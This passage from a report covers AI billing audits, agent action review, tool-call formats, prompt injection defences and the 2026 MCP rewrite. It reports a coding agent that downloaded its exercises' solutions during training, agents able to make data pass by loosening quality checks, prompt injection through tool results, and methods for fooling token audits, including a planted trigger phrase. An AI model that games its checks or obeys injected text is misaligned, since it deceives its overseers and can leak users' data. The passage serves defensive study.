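When a seller charges for each resolved case, the buyer and seller have to agree on what "resolved" means. A customer who gives up and closes the chat can look much like a satisfied one, and the seller has little reason to find out which it was. The seller also has a reason to skip extra checks, which add to its token bill and may not increase the number of resolved cases. Charging by outcome gives the buyer a simpler unit, but the seller still pays for its own model use by the token.

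### Why customers can't check the count

Charging by the token gives a company a reason to report more tokens than the model produced. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. Velasco and colleagues give the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the company could report as the four tokens "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way. A dishonest company could advertise a price 20 percent below a competitor's, report 25 percent more tokens, and earn as much per answer as the competitor while attracting more customers.

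Velasco and colleagues considered whether requiring companies to disclose each token's probability would help, since unlikely splits would then look suspicious. They proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest company doesn't need the longest split to overcharge. With a simple algorithm, it could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent on one small Llama model when the settings let the model choose from nearly all possible tokens. With tighter settings, the figure fell to 0.28 percent.

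They recommend charging by the character, because splitting a word into different tokens doesn't change its length. If output averages four characters per token, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The company keeps the same average profit margin but earns less on text that needs more tokens per character.

This wouldn't help with reasoning that the customer never sees. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output but shows the customer at most a summary of the reasoning. Even OpenAI's usage figures can be incomplete. For its Agents API, OpenAI calls them "best-effort" and "not a final bill", and they don't count cache writes separately. In the cached version of the 40-call example, a customer would see 100,000 uncached input tokens but couldn't tell whether OpenAI had charged $2 or $2.50 per million for them.

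A company can also count tokens honestly but have its model reason for longer than necessary. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that competing providers have a financial incentive to choose the amount of reasoning strategically, and proposes an auction based on both quality and price. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) studies contracts between model companies and clouds, under which the two firms may bear the costs of reasoning differently.

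Even visible answers can contain padding. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways a provider could secretly make a model say more, the simplest of which was a hidden instruction. On four open models, each method made answers at least 10.2 times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. The questions were multiple-choice, which models can answer very briefly, so the increase would probably be much smaller for someone who asked for a long report.

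### Auditing a token bill

The easiest bills to audit come from gateways, which resell access to many companies' models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent test requests to ten gateways, counted the tokens themselves, and compared the charges with the gateways' published prices, allowing for cache discounts. Some charges didn't match. Chen and colleagues report that such audits have found deviations of up to 62.8 percent. Cache discounts alone could produce large deviations, since a gateway that kept the discount could charge $8.40 for a session that cost it $1.04.

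Token counts can also reveal hidden instructions, which a price per minute or per resolved case would not. *Forty Questions* (2026) compared how many input tokens different providers of the same model billed for the same message. Of the 95 endpoints that could be compared, 19 billed for more tokens than their peers. This suggests that their providers added text, which may have been harmless. A normal count doesn't rule out added text, since some models gave the correct date even though their providers billed no extra tokens.

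Chen and colleagues look for padding by asking each question twice, the second time with an instruction that encourages a longer answer. The instruction makes an honest service's answer much longer but makes little difference if the provider is already padding its answers. With 20 questions, the audit detected padding about 85 percent of the time on average and raised false alarms in less than 2 percent of cases.

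They then tried it on 15 third-party services that offered GPT models, and it flagged seven. They caution that this doesn't prove any provider padded its answers deliberately. All four services offering GPT-4o mini, an older model, passed with a score of zero, while seven of the eleven offering newer models failed, so the newer models may just respond less to the extra instruction.

Velasco and two colleagues designed a statistical audit for companies that report the wrong number of tokens for visible text. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for each answer and subtract this from the reported number. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

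1 + λE,

where E is the number of excess tokens and λ sets how much each answer counts. If the score exceeds 20, the auditor accuses the company. With λ at 0.01 and five excess tokens per answer, the score grows by 5 percent each time and passes 20 on the 62nd answer. For an honest company, the excess averages zero, and the chance of a false accusation stays below 5 percent.

In tests, the audit detected dishonest reporting within about 70 answers. But it needs the model's probabilities for each token, which OpenAI doesn't return for GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor would need an open model or access that regulators require providers to give.

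In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues defeated this audit and two others. They over-reported one answer in ten by 10,000 tokens and under-reported the other nine by 41 each. The audit multiplies these errors instead of adding them up as the bill does, so the many small reductions kept the score below 20. Over 1,000 answers, the bill was 50.85 percent too high.

Audits of hidden reasoning were even easier to fool. In one called CoIn, the company commits to a record of the reasoning, divided into blocks, and the auditor checks whether a sample of the blocks makes sense alongside the answer. Hoque and colleagues repeated the genuine blocks, which inflated the token count by an average of 1,469 percent, enough to turn a $100 bill into $1,569. Another audit, PALACE, predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and answer, and is trained on data from the company itself.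 The researchers planted a trigger phrase in that data, which raised the predictions by an average of 247 percent whenever the phrase appeared in an answer.

In each case, the auditor depended on evidence that the company controlled. Hoque and colleagues suggest having a third party rerun the model, running the model on hardware that can certify what it did, or using cryptographic proofs of the computation. Certifying only the token count would be enough for visible text, but a company could still submit made-up hidden reasoning to be counted.

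In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a system along these lines, TokenProv, for agents that reach models through a gateway. The user signs a spending policy, and the agent's software, the gateway and the provider sign a record of each call as it passes between them. An auditor matches every call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. If a gateway uses one receipt twice and leaves out another, the match fails even when the total looks right.

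In tests on five models, TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. It added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, and the models handled between 94 and 107 percent of their usual volume. These speeds are for signed receipts, and a provider can still sign a false count. Preventing this requires certified hardware or a cryptographic proof. Providers can wait to generate the proofs until someone asks for an audit, but they still have to cooperate.

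None of these papers found a major model company falsifying its counts. The irregularities they reported in commercial services were mostly at gateways and other resellers, which have less reputation to lose. But customers currently have to trust the major companies' counts of hidden reasoning tokens.

### Who pays for checking

Per-token pricing affects safety because checking an agent's work also uses tokens. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI added automatic review to its Agents API, in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools or gain permissions. The announcement mentions "additional token billing".

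OpenAI first released this feature in Codex, where an agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval for anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

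In tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of actions where an agent went too far, such as deleting data irreversibly. It also caught 99.3 percent of attacks, across several kinds, that used outside text to try to make the agent run malicious code or leak secrets. The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can miss harm an agent does inside it.

Trębacz and colleagues don't say what the reviews cost, but a rough estimate using GPT-6.1 Sol's prices suggests that it depends heavily on how much context the reviewer needs. If each of the 10,000 actions takes one call like the cached ones above, at about two cents, the actions cost about $200 in total. If the reviewer reads 10,000 tokens and writes 200 for each review, the 720 reviews add about $16, or 8 percent. If the reviewer has to read 50,000 tokens each time, they add about $73, or 37 percent.

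Even the higher figure is low compared with the cost of a person's time, since 720 manual approvals at ten seconds each would take two hours. But users can also give the agent full access, which involves no reviews and costs nothing until something goes wrong.

Some people seem to consider what automatic review costs them. In a forum thread, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked whether automatic review counted as paid use, because it accounted for far more of the month's activity than the models the customer had chosen. One reply suggested going back to manual approval or loosening the rules if the reviews used too many tokens. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives better advice for reducing reviews, which is to allow specific safe commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, but not every command that starts with "python".

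Other products charge for checking too. In *Will the automatic commit review cost the token in my account?*, a post on the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, sizhang asked about reviews that had started without being requested. A reply explained that they were free for a week and would then cost tokens. Every GitHub Copilot plan still lets developers accept as many suggestions that complete a line of code as they like at no extra charge, but a code review uses both credits and minutes from a separate GitHub service.

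But metering can also restrain agents. An agent stuck in a loop runs up a bill, which gives its owner a reason to notice. Since July, OpenAI has let customers set a monthly limit, after which the API rejects further requests. Under a flat fee, the provider would bear the cost of a runaway agent and so have the stronger reason to stop it.

A spending limit is a crude safeguard because cost is a poor measure of harm. At the prices above, a $5 limit would stop an agent after 23 calls without caching or 238 with it, but an agent can delete a database in one call. The limit can also interrupt useful work, perhaps leaving files in a worse state than before. Codex has a more targeted safeguard, which stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

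It is unclear which effect is larger. The forum threads are anecdotes, and Trębacz and colleagues studied OpenAI's own staff, who may not worry about token bills as customers do. They found that a sizable minority of users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which suggests that people weaken safeguards to avoid interruptions. The finding doesn't show whether people also do so to save a few dollars. OpenAI could find out by making automatic review free for a random half of eligible projects, then comparing how many projects in each half turn it on and how often their agents do damage.

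## How a model asks for a tool to be run

OpenAI's automatic reviewer can stop an agent's action only because the agent has to request it first. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) reports that most model providers have adopted the form of tool call that OpenAI introduced in June 2023, in which the model gives a function's name and its arguments. Agents can now also type commands directly into a computer or write programs that call tools. These methods often get more done but make the agents' actions harder to check.

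### From a description to a result

A developer starts by describing each function in JSON Schema, a way to specify which fields a piece of JSON must have and what can go in them. For the weather assistant, the description might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_current_temperature",
  "description": "Get the current temperature in a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
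      "location": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "unit"]
  }
}
```

The `enum` list allows only two units, and the `required` list makes both arguments compulsory.

The chat template turns this description into text and adds it to the model's context, the tokens the model reads before it answers. The description therefore works as an instruction. A vague one can lead an agent to call the wrong tool or skip one it needs (*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, 2026).

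Software can introduce errors into a developer's correct schema before the model reads it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 team at the Institute of Foundation Models on its open models, gives an example. The team's software rewrote schemas in a shorter notation, and for an airline booking tool it left out the fields that describe a passenger. The model sometimes guessed `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, and those calls failed. Fixing the bug raised accuracy on BFCL, a standard test of tool calling, from 74.65 to 76.98 percent.

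The model then writes its request. Anthropic's API returns this as a `tool_use` block with an ID, the function's name and the arguments, as the company's *Handle tool calls* explains. The developer's program sends back a `tool_result` with the same ID, so the model can match results to calls when it makes several at once.

Developers can usually check or block a call before it runs, but not for every tool. Anthropic runs its "server tools", such as web search, on its own computers, and says they have usually finished by the time the developer's program sees the call.

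### The same call in different formats

Providers agree that a tool call should contain a name and arguments, but they format it differently. The differences are easy to see in open-weight models, because anyone can read their chat templates. *ACLArena* (2026) describes the format of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, *Reframe* (2026) reproduces the Qwen3.5 format, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) documents a model designed to run on the user's device.

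| Format | A call to the temperature function |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | The function's name, with the arguments as a string of JSON |
| Anthropic's API | A `tool_use` block with the name, and the arguments as an object called `input` |
| Qwen3 | One JSON object with the name and arguments, between two tags |
| Qwen3.5 | A tag with the function's name, containing a separate tag for each argument |
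| Muse Glimmer | Similar tags with the model's own prefix, and JSON only for lists and objects |

Alibaba switched from JSON to tags between two generations of its models. JSON is awkward for long pieces of code because every quotation mark and line break inside a JSON string needs an extra character. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for using tags. Developers who use a standard API may never notice such a change, since the software that runs the model translates its output.

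### What a change of format costs

Models rarely make mistakes in a format they know. *ToolSpec* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen2.5 models followed the required format more than 99 percent of the time. Unfamiliar formats are much harder. The Qwen team tested ten models on the formats of five coding tools. GPT-5.2 wrote correct calls between 14 and 84 percent of the time, depending on the tool, and GLM-4.7 scored 100 percent with one tool and 0 percent with another. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored at least 83 percent with all five, but the Qwen team had built the test and trained the model to handle varied formats.

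*Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) measured the effect of syntax on newer models. Eight models attempted 55 tasks on a desktop computer. The models wrote their actions as native tool calls, Python-style function calls or JSON in a code block, and the software translated all three into the same actions. Changing only the syntax moved Kimi K3's average score by about 21 points. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier. The middle 80 percent of its average scores fell between 84 and 94 percent across 126 setups, which also varied in tool design and in how much history the model received.

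Redesigning the tools had even larger effects. Kimi K3 scored 88 percent with separate tools for clicking, dragging and typing, but 33 percent with a single tool for all of these. Qwen3.8 Flash Next did better with the single tool, scoring 82 percent with it and 29 percent with separate tools. In one failed task, it gave a screen position as a list containing the number 780 instead of the number itself. It made the same kind of mistake three times, and the test ended before it had clicked on anything.

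These figures probably overstate the loss in real products, because the software gave the model no error message after an invalid call. When Zhao and colleagues added one in a further experiment with Qwen3.8 Flash Next, 98.7 percent of the decisions that began with an invalid call reached a valid call within three attempts.

Many models struggle most when a single action requires several tool calls, an arrangement that a safety engineer might want. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote the same tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and tested eleven models. Small changes, such as reordering the arguments, had little effect on most models. But many older models failed almost every time when they had to use separate calls to open a transaction, enter each argument and commit the transaction. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually adopt such procedures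 for reasons such as validation or auditability.

Training can reduce this problem, but only for the kinds of change it includes. Qwen3-4B completed 77 percent of tasks with the original tools and 28 percent with the transaction procedure. Further training on the original tools raised the transaction score by only 2 percentage points, while training on a mixture that included transactions raised it by 34. The gains carried over to new combinations of familiar changes but not to new kinds of change. A company that wanted agents to request permission in several steps would therefore need to get model developers to train for it, as well as publish a specification.

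Developers disagree about how many formats to train on. *ACLArena* argues that mixing them makes the model learn several ways to write the same operation, so it converts everything to Qwen3's format. The K2 team trained on nine combinations of formats for tool descriptions and calls. The Qwen team's evidence favours variety, since its model fixed more software problems when trained on more formats, even with the same amount of data.

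Formats can also spread from one model to another. Much of the K2 team's training data came from other companies' models, so the team had to reject examples that contained DeepSeek's or Kimi's markers for tool calls. A less careful developer could accidentally train a model to use these markers.

Anthropic manages the dependence on training by putting dates on some of its formats. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* lists three dated versions of the tool Claude uses to operate a computer, each of which works only with certain models. A request that pairs a model with an unsupported version returns an error. Anthropic can therefore introduce a new format with a new model and drop the old format when it retires the older models.

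### JSON is common but not always best

JSON wastes tokens on quotation marks, commas and braces. Kutschka and Geiger tested two more compact notations, TOON and TRON, in its place on five open-weight setups. TRON saved up to 27 percent of tokens when models only read the notation, but the setup with the largest saving lost 14 percentage points of accuracy. When models also wrote their calls in the new notation, some calls were unreadable and the models had to try again. Qwen3-32B with reasoning used 8 to 11 percent more tokens than with JSON.

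Kutschka and Geiger also had to put the tool descriptions in ordinary prompts, because providers' built-in tool calling produces only JSON. Developers can't easily adopt a better notation through the providers' APIs, even if a model would handle it well.

Ordinary language can be easier still for some models. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 69.1 to 87.5 percent when models chose tools in plain language instead of a structured format. But *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that native calls made results less dependent on the prompt's wording in some tasks about molecules, though not in tasks about graphs.

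Some of the harm people attribute to JSON comes from how developers use it. An API can force a model to reply with a tool call. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), this reduced accuracy by 50 points, to 10 percent, because models wrote the arguments without reasoning first. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* warned in 2025 that Claude would write no explanation before a forced call, even if the developer asked for one. Without an explanation, a reviewer also has less evidence of why an agent acted.

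### Calling tools from code

If an agent needs the average temperature of 50 cities, it can write 50 tool calls and read 50 results. It can also write a short program that calls the tool in a loop and prints only the average. This second method, called programmatic tool calling, keeps the intermediate results out of the model's context.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls written as code with tool calls written as JSON on 309 BFCL tasks. Code did as well or better with 11 of 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2 percent with JSON and 82.8 percent with code. The other three models, all older ones from OpenAI, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python couldn't read.

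Code helped most when a task needed many calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 began leaving out calls when a task required about 70 of them, but with code it made all 100 in the largest test. In chains of at least 12 calls, where each depended on the one before, code was 18.8 points more accurate than JSON. That second result needs caution because the functions in the test only returned their own arguments, so a model writing code had to work out the intermediate values itself. In a real product, those values might be ones the model couldn't know, such as a customer's account number.

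Code can be much harder to approve. A reviewer who sees a call to refund one customer $40 can judge it from the name and arguments. A program that refunds every customer who meets some condition might refund three people or three thousand, and the reviewer may not know which until it runs.

Developers can keep most of the audit trail if the program runs in a sandbox and can reach the outside world only through their functions. Each refund still reaches the developer's software as a named call, which the software can log or refuse. A person couldn't sensibly approve thousands of these calls, but a rule could stop the program after the tenth refund. Developers can also limit which tools code may call. *advanced tool use*, an unofficial copy of an Anthropic guide, recommends this kind of access for tools that can run in parallel and are safe to repeat. Looking up an order would qualify, but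 issuing a refund usually wouldn't.

### Command lines and Agent Skills

Coding agents often get broader access through a command line, where one line of text can run any program on the computer. The developer doesn't have to describe each program, and models have seen many examples of such commands in training. This is still a tool call, with a name such as `bash` and the command as an argument. But the name doesn't show what the command does, so an approval rule has to interpret the command itself. Some Codex users approved every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything without asking.

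The Qwen team's coding agent learned during training to download the solutions to its exercises from GitHub. To stop this, the team had to interpret the agent's commands, and it blocked any call that contained both a repository's address and a word such as "git" or "curl". The team then inspected the agent's work by hand and found that the cheating had effectively stopped. However, a rule like this covers only the methods that the people who wrote it have thought of.

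Restricting what the sandbox can reach is more reliable than reading every command, provided developers do it carefully. For some tasks, the K2 team blocked internet access in the agent's tools but not in the network. The team acknowledged that an agent could get around this by writing its own program to connect, though it saw none do so. In another case, the team gave its sandboxes a GitHub access token that accidentally gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find the answers to their tasks.

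Anthropic introduced Agent Skills on 16 October 2025. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts. An agent reads a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions only when it needs them, so a large collection takes up little context.

The K2 team used a skill to convert public datasets to its own training format. The skill was a set of instructions for a coding agent on how to find out why a dataset failed to convert, write a small fix and test it, with at most three attempts. The team's general converter had produced nothing usable from one dataset of 96,050 examples, and the agent's fix recovered 86,842 of them.

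A person can read a skill before any agent uses it, which is an advantage over code that a model writes on the spot. But a skill doesn't limit what the agent can do. The K2 team noticed that when most of a dataset failed its quality checks, the easiest way for an agent to get the data to pass was to loosen the checks. The team therefore wrote at the top of the checking program that agents could change the rules only if the user typed a secret word, "ALOHOMORA". Because this is only a written request, removing the agent's permission to edit the file would be a stronger safeguard.

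### When a tool result contains instructions

Tool results reach the model through the same stream of text as the user's request. If a result is an email or a web page, a stranger may have written it, and the model may follow instructions in it as if they came from the user, which researchers call prompt injection. A chatbot might only give a bad answer, but an agent could send someone's private data to an attacker. The instruction hierarchy gives tool results the lowest priority, but models don't always follow it.

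Some defences make the boundary clearer. Muse Glimmer's format, for example, puts a security notice and special markers around outside content. Other defences train the model to ignore instructions in data. These measures don't restrict what an agent can do, but they depend on the model to respect the boundary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve recent ones, including one that marks untrusted text.

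Other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes, one model plans and makes tool calls but never reads untrusted text, and another reads that text but can't call tools. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to Anna, the planning model chooses the steps and the recipient before the other model reads the page. Instructions on the page could distort the summary, but they couldn't add a second email or change the address.

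This protects the plan but not all of the data. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from a document that a stranger may have written. Some systems therefore track where each piece of data came from and restrict what it can influence. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) names CaMeL and Fides as examples.

Separation makes agents less useful. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that a planning model that can't read outside text can't look through a project's reported problems and decide which to fix. It proposes letting outside information through only as restricted types of data, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. The planning model could then learn that problem 12 is urgent without reading the report.

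*CapLite* (2026) measured the trade-off between security and task completion on eight small models. Its design fixes the plan in advance, and a checker stops values found in outside text from filling sensitive arguments. With the checker, the models completed 25.6 percent of tasks when there was no attack. Without it, they completed 5.6 percentage points more, but 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4 percent) succeeded. That rate may be low partly because models that fail at most of their users' tasks also fail at many of an attacker's. It would still be too high for an agent that reads hundreds of emails a day and can make payments.

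### Whether separation needs a new format

None of these defences requires a new tool-call format. Developers can put warnings and markers inside the text of a tool result. The dual-LLM pattern needs only two ordinary conversations and some software between them, and *Type-Directed Privilege Separation* reports that its method works with any model, including proprietary ones. Named calls make these defences easier to apply, because the software can check each argument separately. With a free-form command, it would first have to work out which part is, for example, the recipient.

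The present format lacks a standard way to record where data came from. Anthropic's tool call gives the recipient's address but not whether the user supplied it or the model found it on a web page. Developers have to keep that record in their own software. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that mistakes are especially hard to notice at the boundary between software that tracks data and everything around it. An agent that uses another company's tools, for example through MCP, often crosses that boundary.

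An optional field recording where each result and argument came from would help, and older programs could ignore it. Models wouldn't need retraining if the surrounding software filled in the field and enforced the rules. Models would need training to respect the labels by themselves, and the system would again depend on the model, which these designs try to avoid. For now, the lost usefulness is probably a bigger obstacle to separation than the missing field.

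## The Model Context Protocol and its 2026 rewrite

A tool call names a function, but an AI application still has to find and connect to that function. MCP standardizes the connection. A company that wants agents to use its software runs an MCP server, a program that lists the company's tools and carries out calls to them. Any AI application with an MCP client can then use those tools without custom code.

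In July 2026, MCP's maintainers released a version that doesn't work with programs written only for earlier ones. This is probably the largest deliberate change to a convention that competing AI companies share, which makes it a useful test of whether people can still change such conventions.

### How far MCP has spread

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and its main rivals adopted it within about a year. When Anthropic gave the protocol to a neutral foundation in December 2025, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it. The same post reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code developers use to build clients and servers. By July 2026, downloads of the main SDKs had reached close to half a billion a month, according to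 the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Downloads greatly overstate the number of users. Many companies automatically test their software on a fresh machine every time the code changes, and each test can download the SDK again. A team that makes 50 changes a day could account for a thousand downloads a month before it has any users. Other software packages also include the SDK, so some people download it without using MCP.

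Counts of servers have a similar problem. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, found 20,359 servers in the official public registry, but 59.5 percent had published only one version. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that more than half of the projects on six unofficial marketplaces were invalid or of little value.

Figures on actual use are scarcer. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers and that millions of people use them every day. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP reached 98 times their January level by August. The starting level may have been low, and one request can produce several calls, but the number of calls more than doubled during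 August.

Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls that Agent Skills partly eclipsed MCP once developers saw that an agent with a command line could do most of what MCP did. He has since returned to MCP, partly because its tools are easier to audit and control than a command line with internet access.

### Why the first design failed at scale

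Anthropic designed MCP to connect one client application to a server program on the same computer (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The two programs began with a handshake, an exchange of messages that established which protocol version they would use and which features each supported. Both stored this information for the rest of the session. The server could also send requests to the client, for example to ask the user a question.

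This worked well on a laptop. But a busy online service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them, and only the copy that opened a session had a record of it. With three copies and evenly spread requests, two out of three later requests would reach a copy without that record. Operators therefore had to send each client back to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared store of sessions. A dropped connection also lost the session, and clients needed extra code to recover.

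### What the new version changed

The new version has no handshake and no session. Each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. For the weather assistant, a call to the temperature tool changes as follows:

| | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | An `initialize` exchange | Nothing required |
| Protocol version | Agreed in that exchange | Stated in every request |
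| Client's features | Stated in that exchange | Stated in every request |
| Session header | `Mcp-Session-Id: 1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b` | None |
| Method header | None | `Mcp-Method: tools/call` |
| Tool header | None | `Mcp-Name: get_current_temperature` |
| Arguments | In the body | In the body |

A client can still look up a server's features in advance by calling the new `server/discover` method. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires servers to support this method but makes it optional for clients.

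Applications can still keep information between calls, but they have to do it themselves. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of a shopping cart. One tool creates the cart and returns an ID, known as a handle, which the model includes in later calls to add items or check out. The model can pass the handle from one tool to another because the handle is visible to the model, unlike the old session ID.

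The new version also changes how a server asks the user something partway through a call. The server now replies with its question, such as whether to delete three files, instead of holding a connection open. The client then sends the original call again with the answer. Servers may ask only while they are handling a request, so every question can be traced to something the user or the agent started. The database company Supabase, whose server didn't use sessions, had found such questions hard to support. It now expects its tools to ask before running a query that would delete data.

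The stricter authorization rules address a risk that arises when one client connects to many servers, each of which may use a different login service. In a mix-up attack, a malicious login service tricks the client into handing over a code that a legitimate service issued. Login services should now identify themselves in their replies, and clients must check that identity before using the code. Clients must also never reuse one service's credentials with another.

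For now, clients have to perform the identity check only if the login service identifies itself, which leaves a gap. The Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate says that in a future version, clients will be expected to reject replies without this information. Like Google's rules for email, the requirement gives login services time to comply before clients reject their replies.

Finally, the maintainers deprecated three features, marking them for later removal. Roots lets a client send a server a list of relevant folders, which developers can instead pass as ordinary arguments. Sampling lets a server request text from the client's model, and developers can replace it by calling a model company's API directly. Logging sends a server's log messages to the client, and developers can use standard logging tools instead.

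### How the maintainers managed the change

The maintainers froze the text of a release candidate on 21 May 2026, which gave developers about ten weeks to test it. On release day, 28 July, all four main SDKs supported the new version. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that large infrastructure providers had production versions running within days.

The same release introduced MCP's first formal deprecation policy. Maintainers must wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. They must also explain how to migrate, and any replacement they name has to be part of the official specification by then.

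The policy didn't cover the biggest change in the release, the removal of the handshake and sessions. Zuplo, which sells API software, points out that the maintainers deleted both without deprecating them first. The maintainers argued that a change this basic needed a clean break and said they didn't intend breaking changes to be the norm. Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP* (2026) warns that the twelve months apply to individual features and don't guarantee that old and new programs will work together.

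In November, the maintainers adopted a six-month release cycle. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules the next version for 30 March 2027 and later ones for the last Tuesday of each September and March. In a regular cycle, the maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before the release. During the last month, they accept only critical security fixes and fixes for release-blocking faults.

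The fixed dates lengthen the deprecation window slightly, because maintainers can remove a feature only in a new version. The twelve months for Roots, Sampling and Logging end on 28 July 2027, so the earliest they could be removed is the release of 28 September 2027. A feature deprecated on 30 March 2027 could last even longer, because the March 2028 release should fall on the 28th, two days before the twelve months end. Under a strict reading of the policy, maintainers could not remove that feature until September 2028.

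### Most servers still use the old version

The maintainers have set no date for retiring the old versions, and they can't switch off other people's servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client and a server can't work together if one supports only the new version and the other supports only an old one, so at least one of them has to support both.

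Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured how many servers have changed. They drew 1,000 servers at random from the official registry and sent each of them an old-style and a new-style opening request, without logging in. They did this on 24 October and again on 24 November.

| Versions the server answered | October | November |
|---|---|---|
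| Old only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New only | 29 | 26 |
| Unknown (login required, unreachable or unclear) | 374 | 451 |

Among servers whose versions were visible, 80 percent supported only the old version in October and 73 percent in November, four months after the release. Some of that drop came from servers that stopped responding, including 46 old-only servers on a single host with connection failures.

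Following the same servers over time gives a better measure. Of 422 servers that showed only the old version in October and were still visible in November, 27 had added the new one. Seventeen of the 27, including 16 that shared an internet domain, had demanded a login for the new-style request in October, so they may already have supported the new version. Excluding all servers with that uncertainty leaves 386, of which 10, or 2.6 percent, added the new version in a month.

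At 2.6 percent a month, half of the servers that still support only the old version would add the new one in a little over two years. At the higher rate, 27 of 422 in a month, that would take about ten months. These forecasts are uncertain because they rest on one month of data, and they differ widely. But adoption has clearly advanced since August. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the new version on only 3 of 188 servers four weeks after the release, though it used a somewhat different method.

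The November figures also show why client developers can't drop the old version. A client that supported only the new version could connect to 149 of the 549 visible servers (27 percent), while one that supported only the old version could connect to 523 (95 percent). As long as clients keep supporting the old version, owners of old servers lose few connections by waiting to upgrade, a problem IPv6 has also faced for decades.

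But supporting both versions takes much less work for MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a popular toolkit, FastMCP, whose latest version lets one server answer old and new clients without changes to the application. *MCP 2026-07-28 Support in AISIX AI Gateway* describes a commercial adapter that translates in both directions, so an old client can use a server that supports only the new version.

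Wang and colleagues counted servers rather than traffic, so an abandoned hobby project counts as much in their sample as a large company's server. Because big providers such as Amazon and Cloudflare supported the new version immediately, its share of tool calls is probably well above 27 percent.

### What a gateway can now check

Many companies enforce their own rules by putting a gateway between their agents and the MCP servers those agents use. The tool's name used to appear only in the body of a request, so the gateway had to parse every message. Now it can read the name from a header. For example, a shop could let all its agents call `get_order` but only a few call `issue_refund`, and it could limit how often those few call it.

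The header names the tool but normally leaves out the arguments, so a $40 refund looks the same as a $40,000 one. The new version lets developers copy chosen arguments into headers. A gateway could then block large refunds, but the copying could also expose private data, since many systems log headers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) lists this exposure among the risks that the security company Akamai identified.

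Akamai also warned about requests whose header and body don't match. An attacker could put `get_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body, and a gateway that reads only headers would let the request through. Servers are supposed to reject such requests, and the gateway's rule protects the shop only if the server behind it does so. A gateway could compare the two itself, but then it would have to go back to reading the body.

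### The security work moves to developers

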